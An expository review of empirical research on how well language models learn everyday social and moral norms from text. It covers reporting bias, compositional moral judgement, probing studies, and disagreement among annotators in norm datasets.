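The closest test for norms is about how people react when someone breaks one. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took 450 short descriptions of norm violations from a dataset of everyday situations and asked 871 Americans how observers would react. People expected reactions to depend on how well the observer knew the person who broke the norm. Direct confrontations fell from 35% of expected reactions for close friends and family to 8% for strangers, while doing nothing rose from 22% to 60%.

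Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more punishment than people did. The clearest error was that the open models greatly overpredicted gossip among acquaintances. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers *should* do, the models switched from gossip to telling the person off, while people still preferred restraint. The models also missed much of the shame and guilt that people expected close friends and relatives to feel on someone else's behalf.

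Reporting bias would produce errors like these. People are more likely to tell a story about a stranger shouting at a queue-jumper than one in which everyone stays silent. Rai and colleagues mention the overrepresentation of outrage in training text as one possible cause, along with post-training that rewards decisive answers and safety rules that encourage condemnation. They tested only post-trained models, so their results cannot separate these causes. They add that people also tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so the models may be even further from what observers really do.

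An action's absence from text is also ambiguous. People rarely write about eating soup with a fork because it doesn't work, not because a norm forbids it. A model has to distinguish forbidden actions from those that are merely pointless or impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models do not reliably distinguish even impossible events from improbable ones, in tests on 35 models that had only been pretrained.

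### When wording hides the moral ground

A learner that judged new cases by how similar their wording was to old ones would misjudge some of them. It would treat "I took my daughter's phone because she was texting at dinner" and "I took my boss's phone because she was texting at dinner" as nearly the same because they differ by one word, but most people would judge them very differently. It would also miss that failing to repay a loan and never helping a neighbour who always helps you are both failures of reciprocity, because the two descriptions might share hardly any words.

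In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models learn which words occur in similar contexts, but the moral ground of a situation often depends on what a reader infers from it. They consider this mismatch the main obstacle to teaching models moral reasoning. They call it the "pragmatic dilemma", after pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. In their example, a dataset labels both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" as violations of the same moral foundation, authority.

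They first trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to name the moral foundation behind a situation, using 7,500 labelled examples. For comparison, they trained it to say whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. BERT learned to label the film reviews it had seen and did nearly as well on new ones, but it was much worse at naming moral foundations for new situations than for those it had trained on. As they increased the training set from 1,000 to as many as 210,000 examples, accuracy on new film reviews approached 100%, but accuracy rose only slightly on one moral dataset and not at all on the other.

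The labels may partly explain the poor results, however. Many readers would say that throwing a child out of his own birthday party is mainly unkind or unfair, and wouldn't think of authority. If annotators assigned labels inconsistently, no amount of data would let a model predict them all. Liu and Jiang's team also reduced the moral task to two categories to make it comparable with the film reviews. In one dataset, these were loyalty and everything else, and the second isn't a natural category to learn because it combines care, fairness, authority and sanctity.

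They next trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on about 10,000 situations to write a rule of thumb, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs", or to give a verdict. Having Mistral name the moral foundation before answering improved its answers considerably. On one dataset, the word overlap between its rules and the human ones rose from 0.23 to 0.42. The same change did not improve Llama's rules on that dataset and made its verdicts slightly worse.

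They then tried to find out which training examples the models relied on. For each new situation, they sampled training examples and scored each of them:

score = similarity of the model's internal activations for the two situations × probability the model gives to the training example's correct answer

A model that generalises by similarity should be more inclined to give a new situation the answers of high-scoring examples than those of low-scoring ones, and this held in 91% to 99.8% of test cases. The ten highest-scoring examples often had a different moral foundation from the new situation, and having the model name the foundation generally didn't change this. Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were still relying on similarity of meaning and had not learned to recognise a shared moral ground.

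This conclusion seems too strong. For film reviews, only about half of the ten highest-scoring examples had the same label as the new sentence, as one would expect from random picks if the two labels were equally common. Yet models learn to classify film reviews very well, so a model can evidently generalise correctly even when this method links a new case to examples with the wrong label. Similarity between activations also differs from similarity in wording, since a model may learn to represent two situations as alike because they are morally alike. Yu and colleagues found directions for care, fairness and so on in pretrained models, which suggests that some of this happens, though the effects were often small.

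The experiments show that small models trained on a few thousand labelled situations tend to do badly on new ones, but they are weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and trained on far more text. The distinction between wording and moral ground still matters for current models because it affects how much evidence a corpus contains.

### The chance that the next case is new

There is a simple way to estimate how much a sample has missed. It is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who devised it during their wartime codebreaking. Suppose someone has collected N cases and sorted them into kinds, and N₁ of the kinds have appeared exactly once. Then

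p(the next case is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

If a researcher collects 1,000 complaints about bad behaviour and finds 200 kinds that appear only once, the next complaint has about a 20% chance of being of a new kind.

This works because each of the 1,000 complaints can be treated as if it were the next to arrive and compared with the other 999. The 200 complaints that are the only one of their kind would be new, and the other 800 would not. The next complaint from the same source should therefore be of a new kind about 20% of the time.

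More text reduces this probability, but perhaps slowly. In many collections, including collections of words, the number of kinds grows roughly as N^β, where N is the number of cases and β is between 0 and 1. The chance that the next case is of a new kind then shrinks in proportion to N^(β − 1). Starting from 20%, a hundred times as many complaints would reduce the chance to 2% if β were 0.5, but only to about 8% if β were 0.8. Nobody seems to have measured β for norms, but Gordon and Van Durme say that much of the common-sense knowledge they wanted appeared only a handful of times, even in web-scale text, which suggests that many kinds are rare.

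The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every combination of act, place and people is a separate kind, almost every complaint will be new. If the researcher instead groups the 1,000 complaints by moral ground, such as breaking a promise or wasting other people's time, and only five grounds appear once, the estimate falls from 20% to 0.5%. A learner that recognises moral grounds therefore needs far fewer examples than one that goes by wording, provided that the grounds determine the verdicts.

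The estimate also applies only to cases from the same source. A corpus of complaints can show how likely the next complaint is to be new, but not how likely a user's next question is to be new. A model trained on every kind of dispute that people post online could still have learned little about the obligations of someone who finds a neighbour's lost hearing aid, if people settle such things without writing about them.

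### Scale, related norms and other people's reactions

Those who think text teaches norms well can reasonably answer the sparsity objection by pointing out that a small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. If moral talk made up 2% of a corpus of 10 trillion words, the corpus would contain 200 billion words of it, about as many as a child would hear in 40,000 years.

Some of this text is also unusually informative. On one Reddit forum, which has 24 million members according to Nautilus, people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One poster recently asked whether they were wrong to confront their brother, who had proposed at the poster's graduation dinner after the poster had asked him not to. One research team collected 369,161 dilemmas and 11 million comments from the largest known online collection of such dilemmas, according to an abstract quoted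 in *Uniquely positioned to shed light everyday moral dilemmas* (2024). That is about 30 comments per dilemma.

Scale is a less convincing reply to distortion than to sparsity, because another million disputes from the same forum would be distorted in the same way. People rarely ask strangers to judge ordinary behavior, such as holding a door open. But a learner can partly correct for this reporting bias if it learns what people tend to leave out, as larger models apparently did with the color of bananas.

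Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal what the writer takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Sentences can reveal norms in the same way. "She didn't even say thank you" implies that people are expected to say it, and "He was on time for once" implies that he ought to be on time more often. Reactions to a breach are also evidence of a norm, since people apologise for being late but not for being punctual.

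A model may also be able to infer an unwritten norm from related ones. People seldom write about passengers who sit on a stranger's lap, but they often complain about passengers who lean on them or spread into their seat. Anyone who understood those complaints could work out that sitting on someone's lap would be much worse. The models that Strimling and colleagues tested were accurate on rarely discussed scenarios, which suggests that such inferences often work. They still made some large errors, such as those about reading in church.

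*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) offers some evidence that a model does more than repeat verdicts it has read. The paper used a tool to search the public training data of a model called OLMo 2 for phrases from the model's answers. Matching phrases made up a small part of the answers and appeared more in the explanations than in the final decisions. This makes simple copying unlikely, though the model could still have paraphrased verdicts from its training data.

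The results on bystanders limit how much a model can learn from reported reactions. Writers choose which reactions to report, just as they choose which breaches to report, and a glare is more likely to get into a story than a shrug. Text is therefore probably better evidence of whether people disapprove of something than of how strongly they disapprove or what they will do about it. A model trained on such stories could correctly identify jumping a queue as rude but greatly overestimate how often people argue in queues.

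### Predictions of the view

If text is a sparse and distorted record, models should make larger errors in some places than in others:

| Test | If text is a poor record of norms | If learners can make up for its gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Compare norms people often discuss with norms they rarely mention | Much larger errors on the rarely mentioned norms | Similar errors on both |
| Look at the direction of the errors | Models expect too much conflict and punishment | Errors go both ways |
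| Train larger models on more text of the same kind | The errors remain | The errors shrink |
| Add answers from people who were asked to state the obvious | Large improvement | Little improvement |
| Describe a familiar kind of wrong in unfamiliar words | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy holds up |

The punishment findings fit the middle column, but they won't be decisive until someone repeats the test on models that have only been pretrained. The colour findings fit the right-hand column, but colours are simpler than norms.

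Comparing frequently and rarely mentioned norms would probably be the most informative test. Researchers could search the training data of a model like OLMo 2 for passages about each of several hundred everyday scenarios, survey people about the same scenarios, and check whether the model's errors grow as the passages become rarer. They would also need to search for related norms, because a model could work out the rule about laps from complaints about elbows even if no passage stated it.

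## Whether moral judgement is built from reusable parts

The four views differ on whether moral judgement has reusable parts, whether disagreement in the data is noise or information, whether a learner can tell one society's norms from another's using text, and whether learned norms hold in rare situations. If moral judgement has reusable parts, someone who knows how people judge lying and how they judge protecting a brother can work out how they judge a lie that protects a brother. Whether it has such parts affects how much evidence a learner needs.

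### What composition would save a learner

A judgement about a whole is compositional if one can work it out from judgements about its parts and how they combine:

judgement of the whole = f(judgement of part 1, judgement of part 2, …)

A list of 229 acts contains 26,106 different pairs and almost two million sets of three. A learner without a rule for combining acts would need evidence about each combination, but one that had learned f would need to know only the 229 acts.

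The rule f can be more complex than addition. In the earlier example of enjoyment and cruelty, one feature reversed the effect of another, and a learner could still apply the rule to any case. But the same f has to work for most combinations of features. Mikhail would accept this, but a strong particularist would deny it. Composition matters a great deal to anyone who thinks text is a sparse record, because it is one of the few ways a learner could infer what the text leaves out.

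### Judging people by two of their acts

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten large commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on their benchmark, the Moral Composition Arena. They collected 229 short descriptions of acts, mostly from published psychology experiments. A language model graded each act from −2 (an extreme wrong) to +2 (an extreme virtue), and its grade matched the median grade from three human annotators for 90% of the acts.

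They then asked each model about 1,700 times which of two people was morally better, with each person described by a single act. They turned the answers into Elo scores, a system that chess players use for ratings. Every act starts at 1000, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses one:

p(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

new score of A = old score of A + 32 × (result − p(A wins))

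The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the first winner rises to 1016 and the first loser drops to 984. Later, an unexpected win earns more points than an expected one.

For the second stage, they chose 20 of the acts, one for each of the five concerns in moral foundations theory at each of four intensities. They paired acts from different concerns to create 160 imaginary people, each of whom had done both acts in a pair. One had pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car, and had also had drinks with a colleague during work hours behind the boss's back. Each model made 1,200 comparisons between these people, which gave each person an Elo score too.

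If a model simply adds up acts, a person's score should follow a straight line:

score of the person = β × (score of act 1 + score of act 2) + α + remainder

On average, the summed scores accounted for 73% of the variation in people's scores, and the figure ranged from 56% to 80% between models. This shows that the acts matter, but it is weak evidence for addition, because almost any rule that gives some credit for good acts and some blame for bad ones would produce a high figure. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two groups of people whose acts had nearly the same total:

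| The person's two acts | Average total of the acts' scores | Average score of the person |
|---|---|---|
| An extreme virtue and a minor wrong | 2119.0 | 1098.4 |
| Two minor virtues | 2120.1 | 1063.4 |

All ten models preferred the first group, by an average of 35 points, whereas a judge that only added would rate the two groups alike. Under the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. The real preference is probably stronger, because each person took part in only 15 comparisons, too few for the scores to spread out fully. The gap was about as large when Zhang and colleagues used the human grades, and when they matched individual people whose totals differed by no more than 20 points.

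So the models give extra weight to the more extreme act. That is still a compositional rule. Let v be how far an act lies above or below neutral, and let k be a small positive number:

standing = v₁ + v₂ + k × (whichever v is further from zero)

Suppose an extreme virtue is worth 3, a minor virtue 1 and a minor wrong −1. A person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong has the same total as a person with two minor virtues, 2, but if k is 0.2 the first has a standing of 2.6 and the second 2.2. The rule also predicts that two minor wrongs will look better than an extreme wrong with a minor virtue. The models' scores match this prediction, though the totals in that comparison were less closely matched. A learner would need one more number to use this rule than to add, but it would still not need to see any of the combinations.

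The test covers only a small part of the 229 acts, because all the combinations come from 20 of them. The extreme virtues also have longer and more dramatic descriptions than the minor ones. One is about a judge who upholds the law despite death threats and the murder of colleagues, while one of the minor virtues is just that someone enforced a rule. An act's own score already includes any advantage it gets from a vivid description, but that advantage could grow when the act appears next to one with a dull description. The test also can't distinguish adding from averaging, because everyone has exactly two acts and the average is always half the total. If people had different numbers of acts, the two rules could give different results. For example, returning a lost wallet would raise the total of someone who had rescued a baby from a fire, but lower their average.

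The ten models' scores for the 160 people correlated at 0.94 on average. Most of that agreement comes from rating the single acts alike, but the models also tended to agree on how far each person scored above or below the straight line's prediction, with a correlation of 0.57. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a way of combining acts. Some of this agreement may instead come from the method, because every model judged the same pairs of people in the same order. Someone who happened to face weak opponents would have scored too high with all ten models.

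### What would show the same of people

Zhang and colleagues also gave ten of the comparisons to 25 people. When one person's acts had a much higher total, participants agreed with the models 91% of the time. When the totals were nearly equal and only one person had an extreme virtue, participants agreed with the models 62% of the time, with an uncertainty range (49% to 76%) that includes an even split. In those comparisons, two participants agreed with each other only about half the time, as they would if both chose at random.

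These participants never judged the acts one at a time, so their answers can't show whether people's judgements are compositional. To test that, the same participants would have to rate single acts first and then rate people who had done two, three or more of them, including many combinations whose single-act ratings add up to the same total. Researchers would also need to analyse each participant separately, since a group average can follow a smooth rule that no individual uses.

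Zhang and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Dwight Riskey and Michael Birnbaum, which found that when someone has done both good and bad things, the worst deed dominates people's judgement and good deeds only partly make up for it. They also cite work from 2024 in which an average over a character's traits closely matched how people judged the character. If the worst deed dominates, people should prefer someone with two minor virtues to a hero with a minor wrong, whereas the models rate the hero higher. A slight majority of the 25 participants also preferred the hero, so the human evidence is mixed. But a model could have learned from text how good or bad each act is and still combine acts differently from people.

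The Arena also makes composition easy in one respect, because its two acts are unrelated and neither is likely to change what the other means. Particularists mostly worry about features of a single act, such as the motive for a lie. Whether a model can combine those features is a separate question, which researchers have studied by looking inside small models.

### When a model begins to combine words

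A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used probes to follow OLMo-2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through early pretraining. The model's developers published 37 versions, saved every 1,000 training steps, and the model processes about two million tokens per step.

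Each probe had to tell apart the two halves of minimal pairs. In one set, a single loaded word made the difference. In another, the verb stayed the same and a fairly mild word elsewhere in the sentence changed the moral meaning, so that a reader had to combine the two. Reblitz-Richardson recorded when a probe's average accuracy first reached 70%, and how well a classifier that only counted words did on the same pairs:

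| Difference between the sentences | Example | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| A pleasant or unpleasant word | excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Combined moral meaning | lied to protect / humiliate a brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
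| Syntax | handed the finished / finished the report | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The apparent order of learning, with moral words first, then moral meaning, then grammar, may only reflect how hard the four sets are. The steps follow the last column exactly, with probes succeeding earlier where it is easier to tell two sentences apart by counting words. The lead of moral meaning over grammar is also unreliable. The figure of 5,000 is for an average over four random splits of the data, and in two of them the probe did not reach 70% until step 7,000.

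Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and relies on a different test. The sentences about combined meaning fall into four types, depending on whether the deciding word concerns the motive, the person affected, the consequence or someone's role. A probe trained on three of the types had to classify the fourth, which shares almost none of their deciding words. A probe that had only learned that "protect" is good and "humiliate" is bad could not distinguish giving bread to a hungry stranger from giving it to a wealthy one. In the fully trained model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for word counts. In early pretraining, the probe's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% by step 5,000 and levelled off near 82% by step 9,000.

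This is much better evidence of a reusable part than the order of the steps. However, word counting is a weak baseline because it can't use words it has never seen. A model's activations include each word's usual tone, and "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", so a probe that had picked up tone would transfer fairly well. The sentence about bread is evidence against this explanation, because "hungry" is not a pleasant word but describes the better act. Testing the probe on sentences in which the pleasant word makes the act worse, such as lying to the police to protect a kidnapper, could settle the matter.

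Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model worked out the combined meaning itself or learned it from similar cases in its training text. The deletion experiments on syntax suggest a test. Researchers could remove every passage about lying to protect someone, keep those about only lying or only protecting people, train a new model, and see whether it still distinguished kind lies from cruel ones. If it did, that would be direct evidence that composition makes up for missing text.

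### Stories and bare rules

The same study also tested, in a small experiment, what kind of text helps. Reblitz-Richardson took the model from step 1,000 and gave separate copies further training on tales by Aesop, Grimm and Andersen, on bare rules such as "Stealing is wrong", or, as a control, on writing by Darwin. Probes for loaded words then scored 74% or 75% on all three copies.

The copies differed in how easily the probes failed. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to push the probes' accuracy below 60%. The copy trained on bare rules needed the least noise, 5.6 on the study's scale, compared with 7.4 for the copy trained on the tales and 6.9 for the one trained on Darwin. Part of this difference arose because the bare-rules copy had smaller activations, so the same noise did more damage. After correcting for activation size, the difference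 was about a third as large and only just distinguishable from zero.

Darwin's prose did about as well as the fables, so the experiment doesn't show that fables teach morality better than rules do. The bare rules more likely did worse because they were repetitive. The model nearly memorised them, and training on memorised sentences does little to push it towards a more general idea. Misra and Mahowald similarly found that models learned the construction in "a beautiful five days" better from varied examples than from repetitive ones. If the same is true of norms, a thousand different stories about theft would teach a model more than a thousand copies of the rule against it. The experiment is only suggestive, though, because it used one run for each kind of text.

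### Dilemmas and the concerns behind them

A dilemma sets two moral concerns against each other, so it is a natural place to look for reusable parts. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six concerns, the usual five plus liberty, to separate sentences about each concern from matched neutral ones. Each probe identifies a direction in the space of activations, similar to those Yu and colleagues found in base models.

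The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, while those for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.01. The moral concerns therefore overlap but are distinct, as one would hope of reusable parts. The overlap may reflect emotion rather than morality, because moral sentences tend to be emotional and, as Reblitz-Richardson points out, the study did not include a matched set of emotional but morally neutral sentences.

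For the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 300 short scenarios, 20 for each pair of concerns. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. This sets care against authority. A new probe for each pair of concerns gave a dilemma direction d, and Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much of it lies in the plane that contains the two single directions:

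share explained = |projection of d onto the plane of v(care) and v(authority)|² / |d|²

A share of 1 would mean the dilemma direction is purely a mixture of the two concerns. The average was 0.12, compared with 0.04 for planes made from two concerns that were not in the dilemma and about 0.001 expected for a random direction. The two concerns contributed about equally. A model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results, with 0.09 for the dilemma's own concerns and 0.03 for other concerns.

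That leaves about 88% of the direction unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the remainder represents the conflict itself, but it could also reflect differences in writing style or estimation error. The dilemmas are very short stories while the sentences about single concerns are plain statements, and the study found that this difference in style accounts for at least some of the separation between them. The directions are also rough estimates, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs for 2,048 dimensions.

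In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson estimated the direction for each concern a second time, using published stories written by other researchers. The two estimates for the same concern had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Squared for comparison, that is 0.005 to 0.04, so one estimate explained at most 4% of the other. The second method was a little different and used only five stories per concern, but by this standard a share of 12% is not low. The unexplained 88% is therefore poor evidence that most of a dilemma is something beyond its parts.

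The difference between 0.12 and 0.04 is more reliable, but the same model wrote both the dilemmas and the candidate sentences about single concerns. If that model tends to mention rules and protocols whenever it writes about authority, shared vocabulary would explain some of the match. To judge the nurse's act, a model that represents it as a matter of both care and authority still has to decide which matters more here, and the study did not test how it does so.

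Both probing studies have the same single author and use models from one family, with at most 7 billion parameters. The test of transfer between sentence types covers only the smallest of these models. Larger models may well combine concerns better, just as they did better on the meaning of "let alone", but this is a guess until someone repeats the tests on them.

### One mechanism for morals, manners and prudence

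A part can look moral because researchers compared moral sentences only with neutral ones. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) also compared other kinds of judgement. They wrote minimal pairs in which one version is better than the other by some standard, and five annotators who did not know the intended standard checked them. Of the 227 pairs that passed, 80 were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 concerned prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste or evidence. The other 40 did not concern anyone's conduct.

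They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To measure what a head does, they ran a model on the worse version of a pair, replaced that head's output with its output for the better version, and recorded how far the model's answer moved. They then expressed each head's effect as a share of the total:

share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effects of all heads|

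Using a separate set of pairs, they had already found ten heads in each of 14 models that strongly influenced moral answers. The heads' share was no larger on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence, which suggests that the heads are not specifically moral. The ratio of the share on moral pairs to the share on the other pairs was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". Removing the ten heads weakened the models' preference for the better version by roughly a fifth to a quarter, and by at least as much on the other pairs as on the moral ones.

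When the prompt did not contain "morally", the heads had the same share when something good or bad happened to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle, as when someone behaved well or badly. They therefore seem to belong to a general mechanism for telling good from bad.

Liga and colleagues also examined features, recurring patterns that a second network extracts from a model's activations. An earlier search had selected features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded to the word "morally". The prompt "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as a moral prompt did, and a moral prompt without the word hardly activated them.

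This particular mistake doesn't affect Reblitz-Richardson's probes, because their sentences did not end in "morally". But the general warning still applies, because the component the six moral directions share could be the same representation of good and bad that a model uses for raffles and hedges.

The models could usually identify which standard was at stake. After the words "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. This information had a small effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that carries it weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, and other preferences by less or not at all. The models also distinguished between driving off with one's child's seatbelt unfastened and doing so with one's own unfastened, and often gave the first a harsher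 verdict.

These results are evidence against a separate moral faculty in language models, but not against reusable parts, because a mechanism that handles theft, rudeness and forgotten tents is highly reusable. Such a mechanism might help a model learn norms, since what the model learns from a huge number of complaints about bad manners could improve its judgement of rarer and more serious wrongs. It could also cause mistakes like the one about mumbling at the movies.

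The evidence is limited to models of 1 to 14 billion parameters completing short English phrases. Removing the ten heads also left most of each preference in place, so other components produce much of it, and some of them could be more specialised.

### Moral concepts in 23 models

To combine concerns, a learner needs a usable concept of each one, including how serious different examples are. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) found that models' internal versions of these concepts match human judgements poorly. They examined 23 open models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so small size cannot be the whole explanation.

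The researchers split each of the five concerns into a good and a bad side, such as care and harm, and calculated each model's average activations for the clearest examples of each side. The averages for care and harm pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 of the 23 models, and those for authority and subversion did so in 21, although one would expect opposites to point in different directions. The averages for sanctity and degradation did point in different directions in all 23 models.

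Li and colleagues then checked whether acts that people consider clear examples of a category lie closer to its average than borderline ones do. At each model's best layer, the correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. Finally, they trained probes to recover an act's scores on all ten categories. Probes trained on the best model's activations explained 26% of the variation in those scores.

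The overlap between opposites does not necessarily mean that the model confuses them, because a shared topic can make two averages similar. Helping an injured child and injuring a child, for example, are morally opposite but share a topic. Liga and colleagues tested models from two of the same families and found that they leaned towards the better version in 94% to 97% of pairs when the prompt ended in a plain "is".

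The low correlations partly reflect the human data. Li and colleagues took 251,334 judgements from a large public collection about everyday situations and used only entries that a single annotator had labelled. They did not ask anyone how typical an act was. They calculated it instead, from a judgement score between −2 and 2 and an agreement score between 0 and 4:

typicality = (|judgement| / 2) × (agreement / 4)

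This treats the worst harms as the most typical ones, so a slap can never be as good an example of harm as a murder. Many people might call the slap a better example, because slaps are more common. Individual annotators are also inconsistent, which limits the correlation any model could reach. If two annotators' scores correlated at 0.5, even a model that predicted the average opinion perfectly would correlate with one annotator's scores at only about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. An average of 0.37 is low even by that standard, so the models' concepts are probably blurred, though less than 0.37 alone suggests.

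Care, loyalty and authority may also be the wrong parts to look for. They sort acts by topic, whereas Mikhail's parts, such as intention, cause and means, apply to acts on any topic. A model that represents harm only vaguely could still represent accurately whether a harm was intended. A lie that protects a brother and a lie that humiliates him differ mainly in motive, and a probe could tell most such pairs apart even in the model with a billion parameters.

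## Whether disagreement in the data is noise or information

When two people judge the same act differently, one of them may have misread the question, they may be picturing different circumstances, or they may hold different values. A misreading is noise that a model should ignore, but disagreement that comes from different circumstances or values is part of what it should learn. Most datasets of norms record people's verdicts without their reasons, so a model trained on them cannot easily distinguish which disagreements are misreadings.

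### Where the verdicts come from

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short everyday stories. Paid workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, one to five for each situation, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. One rule was "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers also labelled the rules by how good or bad the act is according to the rule and what share of people would probably agree. Of the 137 workers, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

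The dataset is large, but it offers little evidence of how often people disagree, because most rules were labelled by only one worker each. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found that many of the situations from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" had only a few rules, usually all on one side of the dispute. The rules are one-sided partly because Forbes and colleagues told workers not to write both a rule and its reverse.

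For 400 of the rules, 50 workers each supplied labels. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, measured how well those workers agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The workers scored −0.03, which is about chance level. They may still have agreed about the rules themselves, because they were asked what share of other people would accept each rule. Alpha also falls towards zero when the items are all alike. If most people accepted nearly every rule, workers who always chose one of the top two answers would still score about zero.

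*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) took its verdicts from "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and commenters vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers collected 626,714 votes on 32,766 disputes. In the part of the data they analysed, 54% of votes blamed the other person, 30% blamed the poster, and the rest blamed everyone or nobody or asked for more information. The median dispute received eight votes. The voters are anonymous, and they can often read each other's comments before deciding. People also post disputes because they expect an argument, so *Scruples* probably exaggerates how often people disagree in ordinary life.

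The largest collection is the Commonsense Norm Bank, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled from existing datasets in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. It has 1.7 million examples but far fewer independent opinions. About 87% of the examples come from Social Chemistry 101. Jiang and colleagues rephrased its rules as questions, combined them with situations and reversed them. For example, they changed a rule that it's okay to turn down unwanted trips to say that it's wrong, and labelled the new statement false. They used the verdict in each rule but apparently not the workers' estimates of how many people would agree with it, which were the main evidence of controversy in the original data.

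### Two rules about a wedding

One situation in Social Chemistry 101 involves someone who wants to uninvite a wedding guest for insulting the marriage. Under one of its rules, withdrawing an invitation is reasonable if the guest is no longer a friend, but under another, telling people they can't come after inviting them is "tacky".

Neither rule looks like a mistake, and a single worker could have written both without contradiction. Much of the conflict comes from missing context. The first rule applies only if the friendship is over, and the person who posted the situation left that unclear by calling the guest an "(ex?)-friend". The rules are also about slightly different things, since people can be within their rights and still behave tackily.

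Differing values may explain more of a second conflict. Another rule for the same wedding says that people who pay for a celebration may invite whoever they want, while a rule written for a Dear Abby letter says, "It's rude to exclude others from a get-together." The first puts the host's freedom above other people's feelings, and the second seems to do the opposite. But the people who wrote these rules might still agree about any particular party. To find out, researchers would have to describe one party in detail and ask both about it. If they still disagreed, and gave the same answers a month later, a difference in values would be the best explanation.

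Forbes and colleagues asked for rules general enough to cover more than one situation. Conflicts like these are likely because a short general rule has to leave out most of its exceptions.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

Suppose 70% of people think it acceptable to uninvite the guest and 30% do not. A model that has to give one verdict does best by always answering "acceptable", and it will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Varying its answers to mirror the split would make it less accurate, since it would then match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Across many cases,

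highest possible accuracy = average share of people who hold the most common view

Lourie and colleagues imagined an "oracle" that has the true split of opinion on every case but not any particular person's vote. They devised a way to estimate the oracle's score from a limited number of votes. In simulations that resembled their data, the estimate of the oracle's accuracy was off by about 0.1%, or about 1.1% with only three votes per case.

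Researchers can avoid the ceiling by comparing a model with the majority verdict, which it could in principle match every time. But the majority in a small sample often differs from the majority in the population. If five people vote on a question that divides the population 70 to 30, the minority view will win 16% of the time, and the test will then penalise a model that is right about the population. A majority verdict also leaves out the size of the minority.

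A better test asks the model to predict the split. If q is the share of people it expects to approve, and the true share is 70%, its score could be the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −[0.7 × log(q) + 0.3 × log(1 − q)]

Lower is better, and the best possible prediction is the true share:

| Predicted share who approve | Accuracy against a random person | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.63 |
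| 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.93 |
| 99% | 70% | 1.39 |

All four predictions lead to the same verdict and so have the same accuracy, but a model that predicts near-unanimity does much worse on cross-entropy. Its score is even worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by predicting an even split.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. If seven in ten passages about uninviting a guest express approval, the model predicts them best by giving approval a probability of about 70%. Pretraining should therefore teach the model something about how opinion divides, though only among people who write about the subject. Post-training that rewards one good answer could weaken this knowledge or make it harder to detect.

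Lourie and colleagues point out that a prediction of 50% is ambiguous. It might mean that about half of people will almost certainly object, or that it is equally likely that everyone will object and that nobody will. They changed the final step of their models to output a probability for each possible split. For a question the model confidently predicts to be controversial, most of the probability would be near an even split, while for a question it can't predict well, the probability would be spread widely.

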